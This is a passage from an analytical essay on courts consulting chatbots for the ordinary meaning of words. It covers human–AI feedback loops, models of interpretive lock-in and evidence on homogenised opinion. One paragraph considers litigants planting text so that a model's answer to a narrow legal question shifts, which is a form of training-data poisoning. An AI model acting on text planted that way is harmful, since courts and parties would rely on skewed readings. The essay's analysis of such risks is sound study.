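These totals make the best model look worse than it was. GPT-4 gave the same verdict on at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the scenarios, or 91%. Coin tosses would produce that much agreement for about 18%. Some of the wordings are also hard for people, particularly the one that asks whether you disagree that someone is not covered. The human participants didn't answer all nine versions, so their consistency is unknown.

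GPT-4 came closest to human judgment when given the plainest wording. Its probabilities explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policy applied (R² = 0.60). With a cut-off that the researchers chose when they already had the human answers, these probabilities predicted the majority view in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered".

Some chatbot answers differed greatly from people's. In one scenario, an artist fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of *water* from an "internal source". GPT-4's output strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did.

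All of these models are now old. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues in which GPT-5, when allowed to reason before answering, was fairly stable across wordings but still did not match human judgments well. Instability may be easier to fix than this mismatch. The human answers are old too, but because they date from 2023 or earlier, they are closer to the judgments of people unexposed to chatbots than answers to a new survey would be.

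### Is a chatbot good enough for a court?

Newsom's main argument for using chatbots is that they learn from ordinary language, from novels to comment threads. He adds that they take account of context and cost little to use. He also argues that judges can publish every query, whereas they seldom explain why they picked one dictionary definition over another. He finds surveys interesting but "wildly impractical".

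The law professors Arbel and Hoffman make a more ambitious case. In an earlier article, they proposed "generative interpretation", in which courts use language models to help read contracts. Critics replied that nobody could test the method because legal meaning has no answer key. To create one, Arbel and Hoffman took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked lay people, lawyers and language models to predict it from the rest. Lay people chose the right answer about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Lawyers were right 59% of the time, and language models 88%.

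People signed those terms without knowing about the experiment, so the models can't have scored well by influencing the answers they were graded against. But the test measures how well a model can infer what two parties agreed, while the question in *Snell* was how the public uses a word. A model could be excellent at inferring contract terms because commercial contracts resemble each other, and still misjudge what most people would call landscaping.

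In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that the published experiments are unreliable because small changes to a prompt or setting can reverse the result. They also argue that even if a model were perfectly stable, those who favor using it would still have to show that it measures what the relevant community of speakers means. They compare using a model without that evidence to estimating the temperature of the sun by surveying people who eat breakfast cereal. Even a large, careful survey would only show what those people think the temperature is.

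The comparison is a little unfair, because a word's ordinary meaning depends in large part on what people think it means. The demand for evidence is still reasonable, and the insurance scenarios suggest that the models tested there don't yet meet it.

Arbel and Hoffman reply that human interpreters are unreliable too. They reanalysed a study by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, who generated 2,000 rephrasings of each of five contract disputes. By their calculation, GPT-4.1's answer changed on at most 3% of rephrasings in two of the disputes and 2–9% in a third. In the other two, it changed on 28% to 52%, depending on the dispute and the measure. Judges are most likely to consult a chatbot on questions that dictionaries have failed to settle, as Newsom did, and its answers may well be least stable on those questions.

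They also point out that GPT-4.1 came about as close to average opinion as a typical individual did. On disputed questions, such as whether a taco is a sandwich, the model missed the human average by 19.7 percentage points, and the typical respondent missed it by 21 to 23. This gives reason to doubt that a single judge's intuition would do better. The model compares less well with Roberts's poll, because when 100 people answer independently, their errors largely cancel, and their average would typically miss by only about two points. Asking one model 100 times doesn't have this effect, because every answer has the same bias. Adding other models helps only to a limited extent because their errors are strongly correlated, as Arbel and Hoffman found.

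A poll of 100 people may also be practical. The insurance study recruited more than 1,300 participants online, and trademark lawyers already use consumer surveys in court.

Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that even a model that perfectly reproduced what ordinary people think wouldn't be enough, because a judge would still have to choose what to ask and how much context to include. A judge with a dictionary could conclude that the rule against vehicles in the park bans baby strollers, because a stroller is a means of carrying something. To see why that is absurd, the judge has to ask Fuller's question about the rule's purpose, which involves values as well as facts about usage. Pruss and Allen also deny that crowdsourcing the meaning of a law would make it more democratic. Their argument seems right to me, but it applies equally to Roberts's poll, so it counts against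 the ordinary-meaning rule more than against chatbots.

The two sides are closer on practice than on theory. Arbel and Hoffman don't want models to replace judges. They would let each party submit a model's output as evidence, provided it disclosed the model, version and prompt and the other side could run its own query. They liken a judge who looks up a word with a chatbot to one who opens a dictionary, and ask mainly that the judge be open about it. But a judge who privately runs the disputed contract through a model has, in their view, commissioned an expert report that nobody can cross-examine. Scher (2026) argues that relying on a chatbot may even breach the ethics rules against private communications about a case. Waldon and colleagues want judges to stop asking chatbots what words mean and instead use them to find arguments that everyone has overlooked.

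### From chatbot to court and back

A chatbot's definition creates a feedback loop in law only if a court includes it in an opinion and lawyers or the public rely on it. Later models must then learn from text that includes the opinion, and a later court must ask a chatbot about the word again.

Chatbot definitions have certainly entered opinions, since Newsom printed them. Both of his opinions were concurrences, however, and these don't bind other courts.

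People have also passed on the *Snell* definition. Losey reposted all 6,485 words of the concurrence and urged readers to share it. *Judge Suggests Courts Should Consider Using "AI-Powered Large Language Models"*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quoted only the introduction and conclusion, which leave out the definition. Sharing the definition doesn't show that anyone relies on it. Evidence of reliance would be a brief that cites ChatGPT's definition or an insurer that pays a claim because of it. For now, this link has been argued for but not demonstrated.

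The feedback would be much stronger if a majority opinion adopted a chatbot's reading, because precedent can require later judges to apply a reading they find unconvincing. In *Deleon*, Newsom had to apply a reading of "physically restrained" that he thought was wrong because of earlier decisions. He would have had to do the same if the earlier judges had taken their reading from a chatbot.

There is strong reason to suspect that judicial opinions reach later models, but little proof. Opinions are public, and according to Waldon and colleagues, Elon Musk announced in 2024 that his company was adding "all court cases" to the training data of its chatbot, Grok. Nobody has shown that the *Snell* concurrence changed any model's output about landscaping.

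Newsom considered whether litigants might plant text to influence a model, and thought it almost inconceivable that they could add enough to matter among 400 billion words. But very little of that text is about whether a trampoline is landscaping. Purushothama and colleagues think models answer questions about meaning largely by drawing on what people have written *about* words, as the echo of Wikipedia in *Snell* also suggests. If so, one widely copied opinion could noticeably affect a model's answer to a narrow question without anyone intending it.

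A chatbot that can search the web can use a court opinion without being retrained on it. If someone asks it about trampolines and landscaping today, its answer may well draw on *Snell*, including ChatGPT's 2024 reply.

After *Snell*, courts consulted chatbots about a different phrase in *Deleon* and about common knowledge in *Ross*. Neither case involved a word that a chatbot had already defined for a court, so the closed loop is possible, but nobody has observed it. Precedent may also interrupt the loop, because once a court has settled what a phrase means in a particular statute, later judges will normally follow that decision without asking a chatbot. The loop is more likely when the same word appears in a different law or policy.

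Under the ordinary-meaning rule, judges are also supposed to give words the meaning they had when the text was written, so a reading that people later adopt from an AI shouldn't change the meaning of an old policy like Snell's, which dated from 2017. Newsom hoped engineers would find a way to limit a query to a particular period, which would help if the model really drew only on writing from that time. But the rule doesn't protect a policy signed today from any AI readings that people have already adopted.

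Contracts could produce a tighter loop than court opinions. Arbel and Hoffman expect parties to start writing "Choice of Model" clauses, which name the AI that will help interpret their agreement. The parties could then run the contract through that model before signing, see how it would fill each gap, and leave the gap where they like the answer. There is little to object to in that case, because they have knowingly adopted the model's reading.

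The position is less clear if one party disliked the answer but signed anyway. Arbel and Hoffman also concede that their method assumes people wrote the contract. A model can predict a missing term because human bargaining left traces in the rest of the document. If an AI drafted the contract, another AI may recover the term only because models write alike.

### Is a dictionary any different?

Dictionaries also influence the usage they record, and they don't prevent judges from choosing the answer they want. Pruss and Allen describe a 2022 case in which a Florida judge struck down the mask mandate on public transport. The judge said "sanitation" could mean cleaning something or keeping it clean, and chose the first sense, which excluded masks. Other scholars who analysed the word reached the opposite conclusion.

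But a dictionary has a date on it, and one that Newsom consulted was from 2014, so no chatbot can have influenced its definition of landscaping. Anyone can check the same edition years later, whereas a company may withdraw or alter the model that a judge used. Newsom says that editors at Merriam-Webster spend a couple of hours a day reading published material for new words and uses, and that a definer then weighs the examples they collect. As more of that material comes from chatbots, later editions will probably include some chatbot usage too, although editors at least have a chance to notice it.

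Judges can also see when dictionary definitions differ. Newsom realised that "landscaping" was difficult because the definitions he consulted supported different conclusions. Had he started with ChatGPT, he would have seen one fluent definition that fitted his own impressions, and he might have stopped there.

### Do unusual readings disappear first?

In *The Dead Law Theory*, Catanzaro argues that language models manipulate symbols without access to their meaning, so using them to interpret law is a category error that better technology can't fix. He therefore thinks the debate over their reliability overlooks the main problem. His argument is weaker when applied to ordinary meaning, because a judge can learn how people use a word from a printed dictionary, which has no access to meaning either.

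He predicts that as AI-generated text fills the sources that later models train on, the resulting degradation will eliminate marginal claims first. He argues that life and liberty depend on these claims.

The statistical part is plausible. Suppose one text in 100 uses a word in an unusual sense, and a new model learns the word from 100 texts by an earlier model that uses that sense at the same rate. The chance that none of those texts contains the unusual sense is 37% (0.99 to the hundredth power). For a sense found in one text in ten, the chance is less than one in 30,000. A sense that drops out can return only through human writing.

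With 10,000 texts, however, even the rarer sense would almost certainly survive. Losing a sense by chance is therefore mainly a problem for narrow questions that few people have written about. A model that favours the most common answer is a greater threat, because it can drop a minority reading no matter how much text there is. The face-judging network described earlier similarly exaggerated a small majority in its training data.

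If unusual readings disappeared, defendants would sometimes benefit. In *Deleon*, the common reading, on which restraint requires physical contact or a device, favoured the defendant, and the more unusual one lengthened his sentence. Catanzaro's phrase "marginal claims" covers both rare uses of a word and legal claims by people in a weak position, which are different things.

Arbel and Hoffman's experiments offer some indirect evidence for the worry that models interpret unusual agreements as more standard than they are. The models they tested were nearly perfect at recovering terms that were normal for the type of deal, but were right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual. However, the models made these errors in a single pass, with no degraded training data, and the human readers did worse. In one contract, most of the lawyers who answered incorrectly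 chose the arrangement that was probably standard in the industry.

A direct test would train a series of models, each partly on legal text that the previous one wrote, and count which interpretations survived. It would need to track both how common each interpretation is and who benefits from it.

The people most at risk are probably those whose usage is rare in the training data. Newsom worried about communities with little internet access, whose speech may be missing from that data. Arbel and Hoffman mention a dispute between an Orthodox cantor and a Miami Beach hotel over whether his Passover engagement included a second Seder, which Orthodox and Reform Jews treat differently. Arbel and Hoffman would not use a model in such a case unless the parties had asked for one. People in the cantor's position can protect themselves by spelling out what they mean in the contract, but only if they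 know the other side might understand it differently.

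## Under what conditions would a population settle on one reading?

Nobody has yet observed the closed loop running through several generations of AI models and users. Mathematical models can show where it would lead under stated assumptions. In the two described below, the outcome depends mainly on how much people and the AI defer to each other, and on whether people still lean somewhat towards their own view.

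### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a group of users and one AI who all try to estimate the same unknown number, which could be the average speed of e-scooters in the park. At each step:

1. Everyone, including the AI, takes a new and slightly inaccurate measurement. Each keeps a running average of their own measurements, which is their private estimate.
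2. Each user combines her private estimate with the AI's current belief.
3. The AI combines its private estimate with the current beliefs of all the users.

Users do not talk to each other. How much they defer to the AI depends on their trust in it. A trust of 1 means a user takes the AI's stated confidence at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means the user treats the AI's belief as a tenth as precise as stated.

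The users and the AI mistakenly treat each other's beliefs as new evidence, although those beliefs are partly based on what they told each other earlier. A single measurement can therefore pass from one user to the AI and back to every user, and they all count it again.

Let *N* − 1 be the number of users, *t1* the AI's trust in each user, and *t2* each user's trust in the AI. A user's measurement reaches the AI with weight *t1* and comes back to each user with weight *t1* × *t2*. Added up over all the users, the returning echo has a weight of:

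(*N* − 1) × *t1* × *t2*

If this product is below 1, the echo fades with each round trip. Above 1, it grows every time and soon swamps the new measurements, which arrive at a steady rate. For 100 users, with the same trust in both directions:

| Mutual trust | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | Echoes add about a third to the weight of each measurement, and beliefs approach the truth |
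| 0.1 | 1 | Beliefs still approach the truth, but users become overconfident |
| 0.2 | 4 | Each echo is four times as strong as the last, and users become certain of a wrong value |

A user would notice little at first. At a trust of 0.2, her own measurement first comes back to her with a weight of only 0.04. On the fourth round trip its weight is 2.56, which is more than the original measurement had. Qiu and colleagues checked the threshold with 15 numerical runs at each of three values of the product. At 0.9 the runs approached the truth, and at 1.1 all of them settled on a wrong value.

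If users differ in how much they trust the AI, the relevant figure is the sum of *t1* × *t2* over all users. A user who ignores the AI adds nothing to this sum. In the last row of the table, three-quarters of the users would have to stop trusting the AI to bring the sum down from 4 to 1.

Qiu and colleagues point out that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, since a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. Having millions of users may therefore not make confident error almost certain, though the formula seems to suggest it would. Suppose the AI treats all its users together as no more reliable than one person. Its trust in each is then 1/(*N* − 1), the size of the group cancels out, and the product is *t2*. Users would then have to trust the AI more than themselves to pass the threshold.

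### How large is the error?

The theorem must be that above the threshold a user's combined belief will not reach the truth, because the proof in the appendix measures the error in that belief. As printed, the theorem is about her private estimate, which can't be right, because that estimate is the average of her own measurements and approaches the truth whatever she thinks of the AI. In the model, then, every user still has an accurate unexposed judgment but gives it almost no weight. A developer who could ask for that judgment separately would get the right answer.

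The theorem also doesn't determine how wrong the group will be. At a mutual trust of 0.2, measurements from the first round trip get about three-quarters of the total weight. If those measurements are independent and right on average, most of their errors cancel, and the settled belief of 100 users would typically be off by less than a tenth of the typical error in one measurement.

The result is more worrying if the early measurements share a bias, or if the true value later changes. By then one belief dominates, and the group is too confident in it for contrary evidence to change it. This state is called lock-in.

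For a rule, there may be no true answer to measure. If it is unsettled whether an e-scooter is a vehicle, "confident error" has no clear meaning. But double counting can still happen. If the AI repeats what a resident and her neighbours told an earlier version, she may treat it as new evidence and conclude that the question is settled when it isn't. The town could also be wrong about what share of residents would call the scooter a vehicle, though people's beliefs about that share may change it.

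### A hundred copies of one model

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, each played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions on four topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which could see opinions from the group. They then updated their own opinions according to an assigned level of trust.

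In the Ginsburg run, the agents began in two camps and averaged about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, nearly all of them were close to 0.9. Groups ended near one extreme or the other on all four topics, and the result held across eight runs.

The instructions made this outcome more likely. The authority had to pick one of the existing opinions. The prompts described the authority as having expertise and required the agents to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words, without calling the issue complex. Some agents hedged anyway, including one that called Ginsburg's decision a trade-off. The agents also received no outside evidence, so the simulation doesn't test whether contrary evidence could undo the convergence.

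An earlier design is another reason for caution. Simulated users asked a tutor questions and then edited a shared list of up to 100 statements. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the list, in one case the thalamus, a part of the brain. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the 100-statement limit, and they abandoned the design.

Language-model agents also converge without any authority. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had groups of 20 agents exchange messages with their neighbours in a network for 80 rounds. The agents usually came to agree, but the view they settled on had little relation to their starting views. Groups that began mostly in favour of bitcoin could end up against it, while groups discussing veganism drifted towards supporting it. A standard formula that averages the starting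 views correctly predicted whether a group would end up for, against or neutral 32% of the time, no better than guessing.

The agents seem to drift towards whatever the underlying model already favours. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* that allowing for such a bias cut the error in predicting a group's average opinion by up to 88%. Unlike a hundred residents, a hundred copies of one model share that bias. Running the Ginsburg simulation without the authority would show how much of the convergence the authority caused. Qiu and colleagues' test on real chatbot conversations is more relevant to how people behave.

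### The e-scooter with three kinds of AI

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models how people's writing styles change when they use AI. Each writer has a preferred style and gradually moves towards a mixture of that style and the AI's. Conformity is the AI's share of the mixture. This model suits an open-textured rule better than the trust model does, because the writers aren't estimating a fact. But it is a model of style, so applying it to readings is only an illustration.

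Suppose each resident has a lean towards calling an e-scooter a vehicle, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The town has two groups of equal size, whose own leans are 0.9 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, which matches the town's 60–40 split. Conformity is 0.8 in both groups, and the AI's lean starts at 1.

If the AI never changes, each resident ends up at 20% of her own lean plus 80% of the AI's:

- 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.98
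- 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.86

If developers keep retraining the AI on what residents say, the AI and the residents move towards each other until the AI's lean, *q*, equals the town's average. That average is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8*q*, which equals *q* only when *q* is 0.6. The groups then end at 0.66 and 0.54.

A personalised AI learns partly from its own user and partly from everyone. The table includes one that weights the two equally and one that learns only from its user.

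| | First group | Second group | Gap | Where the AI ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | – |
| Fixed AI | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Retrained AI | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half-personalised AI | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.65 and 0.55 |
| Fully personalised AI | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 and 0.30 |

Retraining moves the shared norm from 1 to 0.6 but leaves the gap between the groups at 0.12. Both groups give the same weight to the same AI, so its position cancels out when one group's lean is subtracted from the other's. Retraining would have brought the AI to 0.6 from any starting point, even if it had first classified scooters as non-vehicles.

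A developer who compared the retrained AI with the town's average would find a perfect match, and the average would be the same as before anyone used the AI. The comparison would not show that the difference between the groups had shrunk by four-fifths.

The gaps are equal only because both groups conform equally. If the second group's conformity is 0.5, a fixed AI leaves the groups at 0.98 and 0.65, a gap of 0.33. A retrained AI leaves them at about 0.56 and 0.39, a gap of 0.17, so retraining brings them closer together. The retrained AI settles at 0.47, nearer to the more stubborn group, because people who keep their own view have more influence on what the AI learns. A group that supplies more of the training data has more influence for the same reason.

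### When people have to answer yes or no

The two groups still differ by 0.12, but a warden has to either let a scooter in or turn it away. If residents give whichever answer they lean towards, the town has settled on one reading, because both groups now say "vehicle". Even the lower figure, 0.54, is above one half.

Whether a population settles on one reading depends on how much people conform. With a retrained AI, the second group switches to the other reading only if conformity is above two-thirds. With an AI fixed at 1, it switches if conformity is above about 0.29. Nobody has measured conformity for readings of a rule. In the face experiment, people switched in about a third of disagreements. That rate is a different quantity from conformity, but one-third is perhaps a more realistic value for conformity than 0.8. At a conformity of one-third, a retrained AI would leave the groups at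 0.8 and 0.4, still giving opposite answers.

In the model, the AI learns from people's leans, but real records mostly contain verdicts. If the AI learns only from these yes-or-no answers, the model behaves quite differently. At a conformity of 0.8, the town can settle into one of three states: everyone says "vehicle", everyone says "not a vehicle", or the groups stay divided and the AI stays at 0.5.

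The AI's starting point now matters. Suppose it starts at 1 and the residents adjust before it has learned much from them. The second group switches sides, the record becomes unanimous, and the AI has no dissent left to learn from. An AI that started at 0 could have led the same town to agree on the opposite answer. Unanimity on either answer can sustain itself once conformity is above about 0.44. Thejaswi and colleagues don't analyse this variation, but it seems closer to how a rule works, and it comes much closer to lock-in than their version.

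The speed of retraining also matters in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which models people who listen to each other as well as to an AI. Everyone in this model ends up with the same belief, and the AI only affects which one. They could disagree permanently if they stayed partly attached to their original opinions, a feature that *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) traces to an older model by Friedkin and Johnsen. The e-scooter calculation has the same feature, which is why its groups never fully merge.

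Acemoglu and colleagues ask when an AI brings the shared belief closer to the truth, so they too assume there is a truth to find. If the AI retrains too quickly, no way of weighting its training data helps reliably across towns that differ in how separate their groups are and how much each relies on the AI. Some weightings do help reliably if it retrains more slowly. Overweighting the majority can also make the shared belief less accurate than it would be without any AI. This happens, for example, when the larger group is twice the size of the other and gets more than 80% of the weight.

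Slow retraining helps in their model because the AI is less likely to feed back views that it has just shaped. In the yes-or-no version of the town, slow retraining can do harm because the AI has more time to convert dissenters before it is retrained on their views. So it isn't clear that developers could protect a rule simply by retraining less often.

### Does personalisation help?

Full personalisation preserves all the original difference between the groups, but half-personalisation preserves only a third of it. Thejaswi and colleagues found the same tendency in simulations with 100 writers. Their measure of diversity fell from about 0.175 to 0.057 without personalisation, but ended at 0.171 with full personalisation.

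However, personalisation doesn't make people's judgments a better test of the AI. A fully personalised AI tells a resident who leans 0.3 that 0.3 is about right. They agree perfectly only because the AI learned its answer from her.

Qiu and colleagues doubt that personalisation prevents lock-in, since it replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, but their formula suggests that it could when trust is moderate. If each AI learns from only one user, the product at a mutual trust of 0.2 is 0.04, compared with 4 for an AI shared by 100 users. To pass the threshold, either the user or the AI would have to give the other's belief more weight than its stated confidence warrants, which could happen with a chatbot that adapts very strongly to its user.

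For rules, the bigger difficulty is that people with different readings use the same park. Two writers can each keep their own style without getting in each other's way. But if one chatbot tells a rider that scooters are allowed and another tells the warden that they aren't, the rider and the warden will disagree when the rider arrives.

An AI for each community might work better than one for each person. Acemoglu and colleagues compare a single global system with local ones, each trained on the people who know most about a particular topic. In their model, the local systems improve what people learn about every topic, and replacing them with a global one worsens learning on at least one topic. A chatbot trained on how one town's wardens and residents apply the rule could give neighbours the same answer while leaving the next town free to differ. It could still reduce disagreement within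 the town, and a small town may not produce enough text to train a chatbot.

### Why people might conform too much

So far conformity has been a fixed number. Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose it, weighing three considerations. Writing like the AI makes a text easier to read, which has a value *b*. Giving up a preferred style has a cost *c*. Being different from other writers has a value *d*. If everyone has the same preferences and *b* is greater than *d*, each writer chooses a conformity of:

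(*b* − *d*) / (*b* − *d* + *c*)

A writer who moves towards the norm also makes everyone else less distinctive, because they now have one fewer different style to stand out from. She has no reason to take this into account. The level that is best for the whole group does take it into account, and replaces *d* with 2*d* in the formula. (If *b* is no more than 2*d*, the best level is zero.)

With *b* = 3 and *c* = *d* = 1, writers choose a conformity of two-thirds, although one-half would be better for all of them. With *b* = 2, they choose one-half, although it would be best if nobody conformed at all. In both cases each writer chooses what is best for herself, so the excess conformity isn't due to anyone's mistake.

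The proof assumes that writers differ from the AI in unrelated ways. For example, one might use long sentences and another old-fashioned words. This isn't possible with a yes-or-no reading, because everyone who disagrees with an AI that says "vehicle" disagrees in the same way. Thejaswi and colleagues show that the effect can then reverse. With a fixed AI, the groups ended at 0.98 and 0.86, and if the first group reached 1, the second would become more distinctive.

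A similar argument may still apply to rules, for a different reason. A resident who adopts the AI's reading saves herself some thought and perhaps a quarrel with the warden. The town loses an independent judgment it could use to check the AI, but she bears little of that loss. But riders and wardens benefit when other people read the rule as they do, and she may overlook that benefit too. We can't determine from the model which effect is larger.

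### Argument, courts and new cases

Both the trust model and the style model leave out argument. Their users respond only to the AI. People in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues do listen to each other, but they only average their neighbours' beliefs. The influence of a view then depends on who holds it and how much others trust them, whereas in an argument, a resident with a good point about toddlers on the path could change the minds of people who had never listened to her before. Averaging also can't produce a view outside the range people started with, but residents who argue about scooters might come up with a new reading, such as one that bans riding them but allows people to push them through.

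These models also give no one the authority to overrule the rest. In them, people change their views gradually, and the AI learns from those views with a fixed weight. A real court or council can change what every warden does at once, and later AI systems will probably learn from its decision. The decision could end a lock-in that residents would never have escaped by themselves, or create one if the judge took the reading from a chatbot and later courts had to follow it.

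In the models, the question also never changes, but in a real park new kinds of devices keep arriving. People who all agree about e-scooters may still disagree about the electric skateboards and delivery robots that come next. A new case can also reopen an old one, for instance if residents who want to keep the robots out realise that their reasons apply to mobility scooters too.

How much new cases help depends on whether people think about them before consulting the AI. Participants in the face experiment carried the network's bias over to faces it had not judged. Residents who have learned from a chatbot that anything with a motor is a vehicle may likewise assume that the first delivery robot they see is one.

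## Are people's readings becoming more alike, and would that be bad?

According to the mathematical models, people who rely on the same AI could come to read a rule alike. To find out whether this is happening, a researcher would ask comparable groups of people about the same borderline cases every year and check for narrowing, meaning a fall in the spread of their answers over time. The cases have to stay the same because some are more divisive than others. If a researcher asked about e-scooters one year and mopeds the next, disagreement could fall without anyone changing their mind.

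For a yes-or-no question, a simple measure of spread is the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree. If a share *p* of people say yes, that chance is 2*p*(1 − *p*). In the town it starts at 48% and falls to 32% if half of the 40 dissenters adopt the AI's answer.

Disagreement can also increase when people adopt an AI's reading, at least for a while. Suppose the AI had said that an e-scooter is not a vehicle, which is the minority reading. If 10 of the other 60 residents switched, the town would be evenly split and disagreement would rise to 50%. Disagreement would fall below its original level only after more than 20 had switched.

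No published study seems to have followed people's readings of a rule in this way. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) point out in *Technohybridism* that research on AI-assisted communication mostly measures effects within single sessions or limited samples, so it doesn't show when those effects add up to a change in how a community uses its words. The nearest evidence is about how people write, what ideas they come up with, and what they talk to chatbots about.

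### Styles, ideas and readings

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review variety in language, perspective and reasoning separately. For language, they cite findings that writing styles are becoming more alike on Reddit and in scientific papers. These findings are weak evidence that people's readings are becoming more alike. Two residents could have the same chatbot polish their letters to the council, one for banning e-scooters and one against, and the letters would sound alike despite taking opposite positions.

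Losing a word can matter more if it means losing a distinction. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes translation systems that strongly favoured the masculine French word for "president" and, after repeated training, stopped producing the feminine plural *présidentes*. If a town lost the phrase "mobility aid", its residents might find it harder to explain why the park rule should let a motorized wheelchair in. But *présidentes* disappeared only from the machine translations, and French speakers still use it.

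The experimental evidence on ideas is better. Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write short stories with no AI ideas, one, or up to five, and the stories were more alike when writers had AI ideas. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six experiments from four studies and found that the ideas of people working with AI were less varied by about 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). The effect is large, but it comes from few studies.

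Coming up with an idea is more open-ended than judging a case. A writer can choose among countless plots, so a suggestion can easily steer her towards one she would never have thought of. A resident deciding whether an e-scooter is a vehicle has only two answers to choose from and may already favour one. The experiments on ideas are therefore more relevant to the arguments people give than to the answers they choose. If all the residents who write to the council get their arguments from a chatbot, the council may hear fewer considerations even though the town still splits 60–40 on the answer.

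### A year of conversations with ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues, who built the trust model, also looked for narrowing in real conversations. They used WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one website over a year. Most of their analysis leaves out 97,809 conversations that looked automated because many began with the same text.

The researchers used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the dataset and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader groups nearer the root. They focused on the 2.5% most closely tied to morality, politics or religion, which they call "value-laden".

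Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on how closely related two randomly chosen concepts are. For each pair, they find the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. If *T* is the number of concepts in the whole tree and *B* the number in that branch, the score is:

1 − log(average of *T*/*B*) / log *T*

The score is 0 if every pair is the same concept twice, and 1 if every pair is unrelated, meaning that only the whole tree contains both concepts. A score of 0.5 corresponds to shared branches of about 2,300 concepts.

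Repetition affects this score heavily, because *T*/*B* is enormous when the two concepts are identical. If a single concept made up a tenth of everything people mentioned, 1% of pairs would be identical. That would lower the score to about 0.3 even if all other pairs were unrelated. A widely discussed election could therefore look like a large loss of diversity.

Qiu and colleagues first tested whether diversity fell over the year. Value-laden concepts became less diverse among GPT-4 users but more diverse among GPT-3.5 users. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both groups. The researchers suggest that diversity may have risen in some cases because people were learning to use the models for more things.

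They then used a regression kink design, which here meant checking whether the trend bent when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences on people's conversations change gradually, so if diversity suddenly starts to fall faster on the day of a switch, the switch is a plausible cause. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches with enough data. For the last update to GPT-3.5, however, only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant downward bend, and the estimate for one of the others was upward.

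A trend can also change because different people start using the website. To allow for this, the researchers studied the most active 1% of users and controlled for who the user was, the date, the language and several other factors. All six measures of diversity were lower after version changes, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. The main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), and another showed practically no effect (p = 0.98). The two significant results came from measures that Qiu and colleagues consider secondary, because those measures ignore how closely topics are related. All six measures describe the same users' messages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

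Even a clear bend would not show that there was a feedback loop, because a new version might change what people write simply by answering differently, whether or not it learned anything from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out every other explanation, and describe the evidence as early-stage.

For readings of rules, the bigger limitation is that the analysis measures which topics people raise. Diversity would be very low if all the residents asked only about e-scooters, even if the town remained split 60–40, and high if they asked about a hundred different rules, even if they agreed on every one. WildChat is therefore weak evidence for or against narrowing.

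### How varied are the models?

Researchers know much more about variety in what models write. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, come closest to studying readings of a rule. They recruited 500 people and asked roughly half of them what amount would be legally reasonable for each of 25 things, such as the notice a landlord gives before entering a flat. They asked 26 models the same questions, 20 times each.

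The models' answers were mostly within the human range but often much less varied. Nearly all of them gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice. People tended to give longer periods, so if tenants adopted the models' answer, they would agree with each other more but also expect less notice. The table shows four other questions, with spread measured as the typical distance from the middle answer.

| Reasonable amount | Middle answer, people | Middle answer, models | Spread, people | Spread, models |
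|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Carmaker's profits spent on extra safety (%) | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Wait before a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 10 | 90 | 8 | 60 |

The models disagreed with each other about detention far more than people did. Someone who consulted several models would get widely varying answers, most of them well above what people consider reasonable.

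*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by models from five developers on questions that the *New York Times* had put to invited writers. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, meaning that no other writer in the comparison made much the same one, compared with 3.4% of the models' main arguments. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping essential hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar, while others discussed topics such as religious purification and the history of advertising.

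The editors presumably invited these writers because they would say different things, so five ordinary residents would probably repeat each other more. Kim and colleagues also warn that the result may not apply to legal reasoning.

Part of the cause may be post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw model into a chatbot. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) report in *Narrowing the Horizon* that earlier research most consistently identifies this stage as the cause. Kim and colleagues found that automatic graders, including two trained on human preferences, tended to favour essays with common arguments over those with unusual ones, which suggests a possible mechanism.

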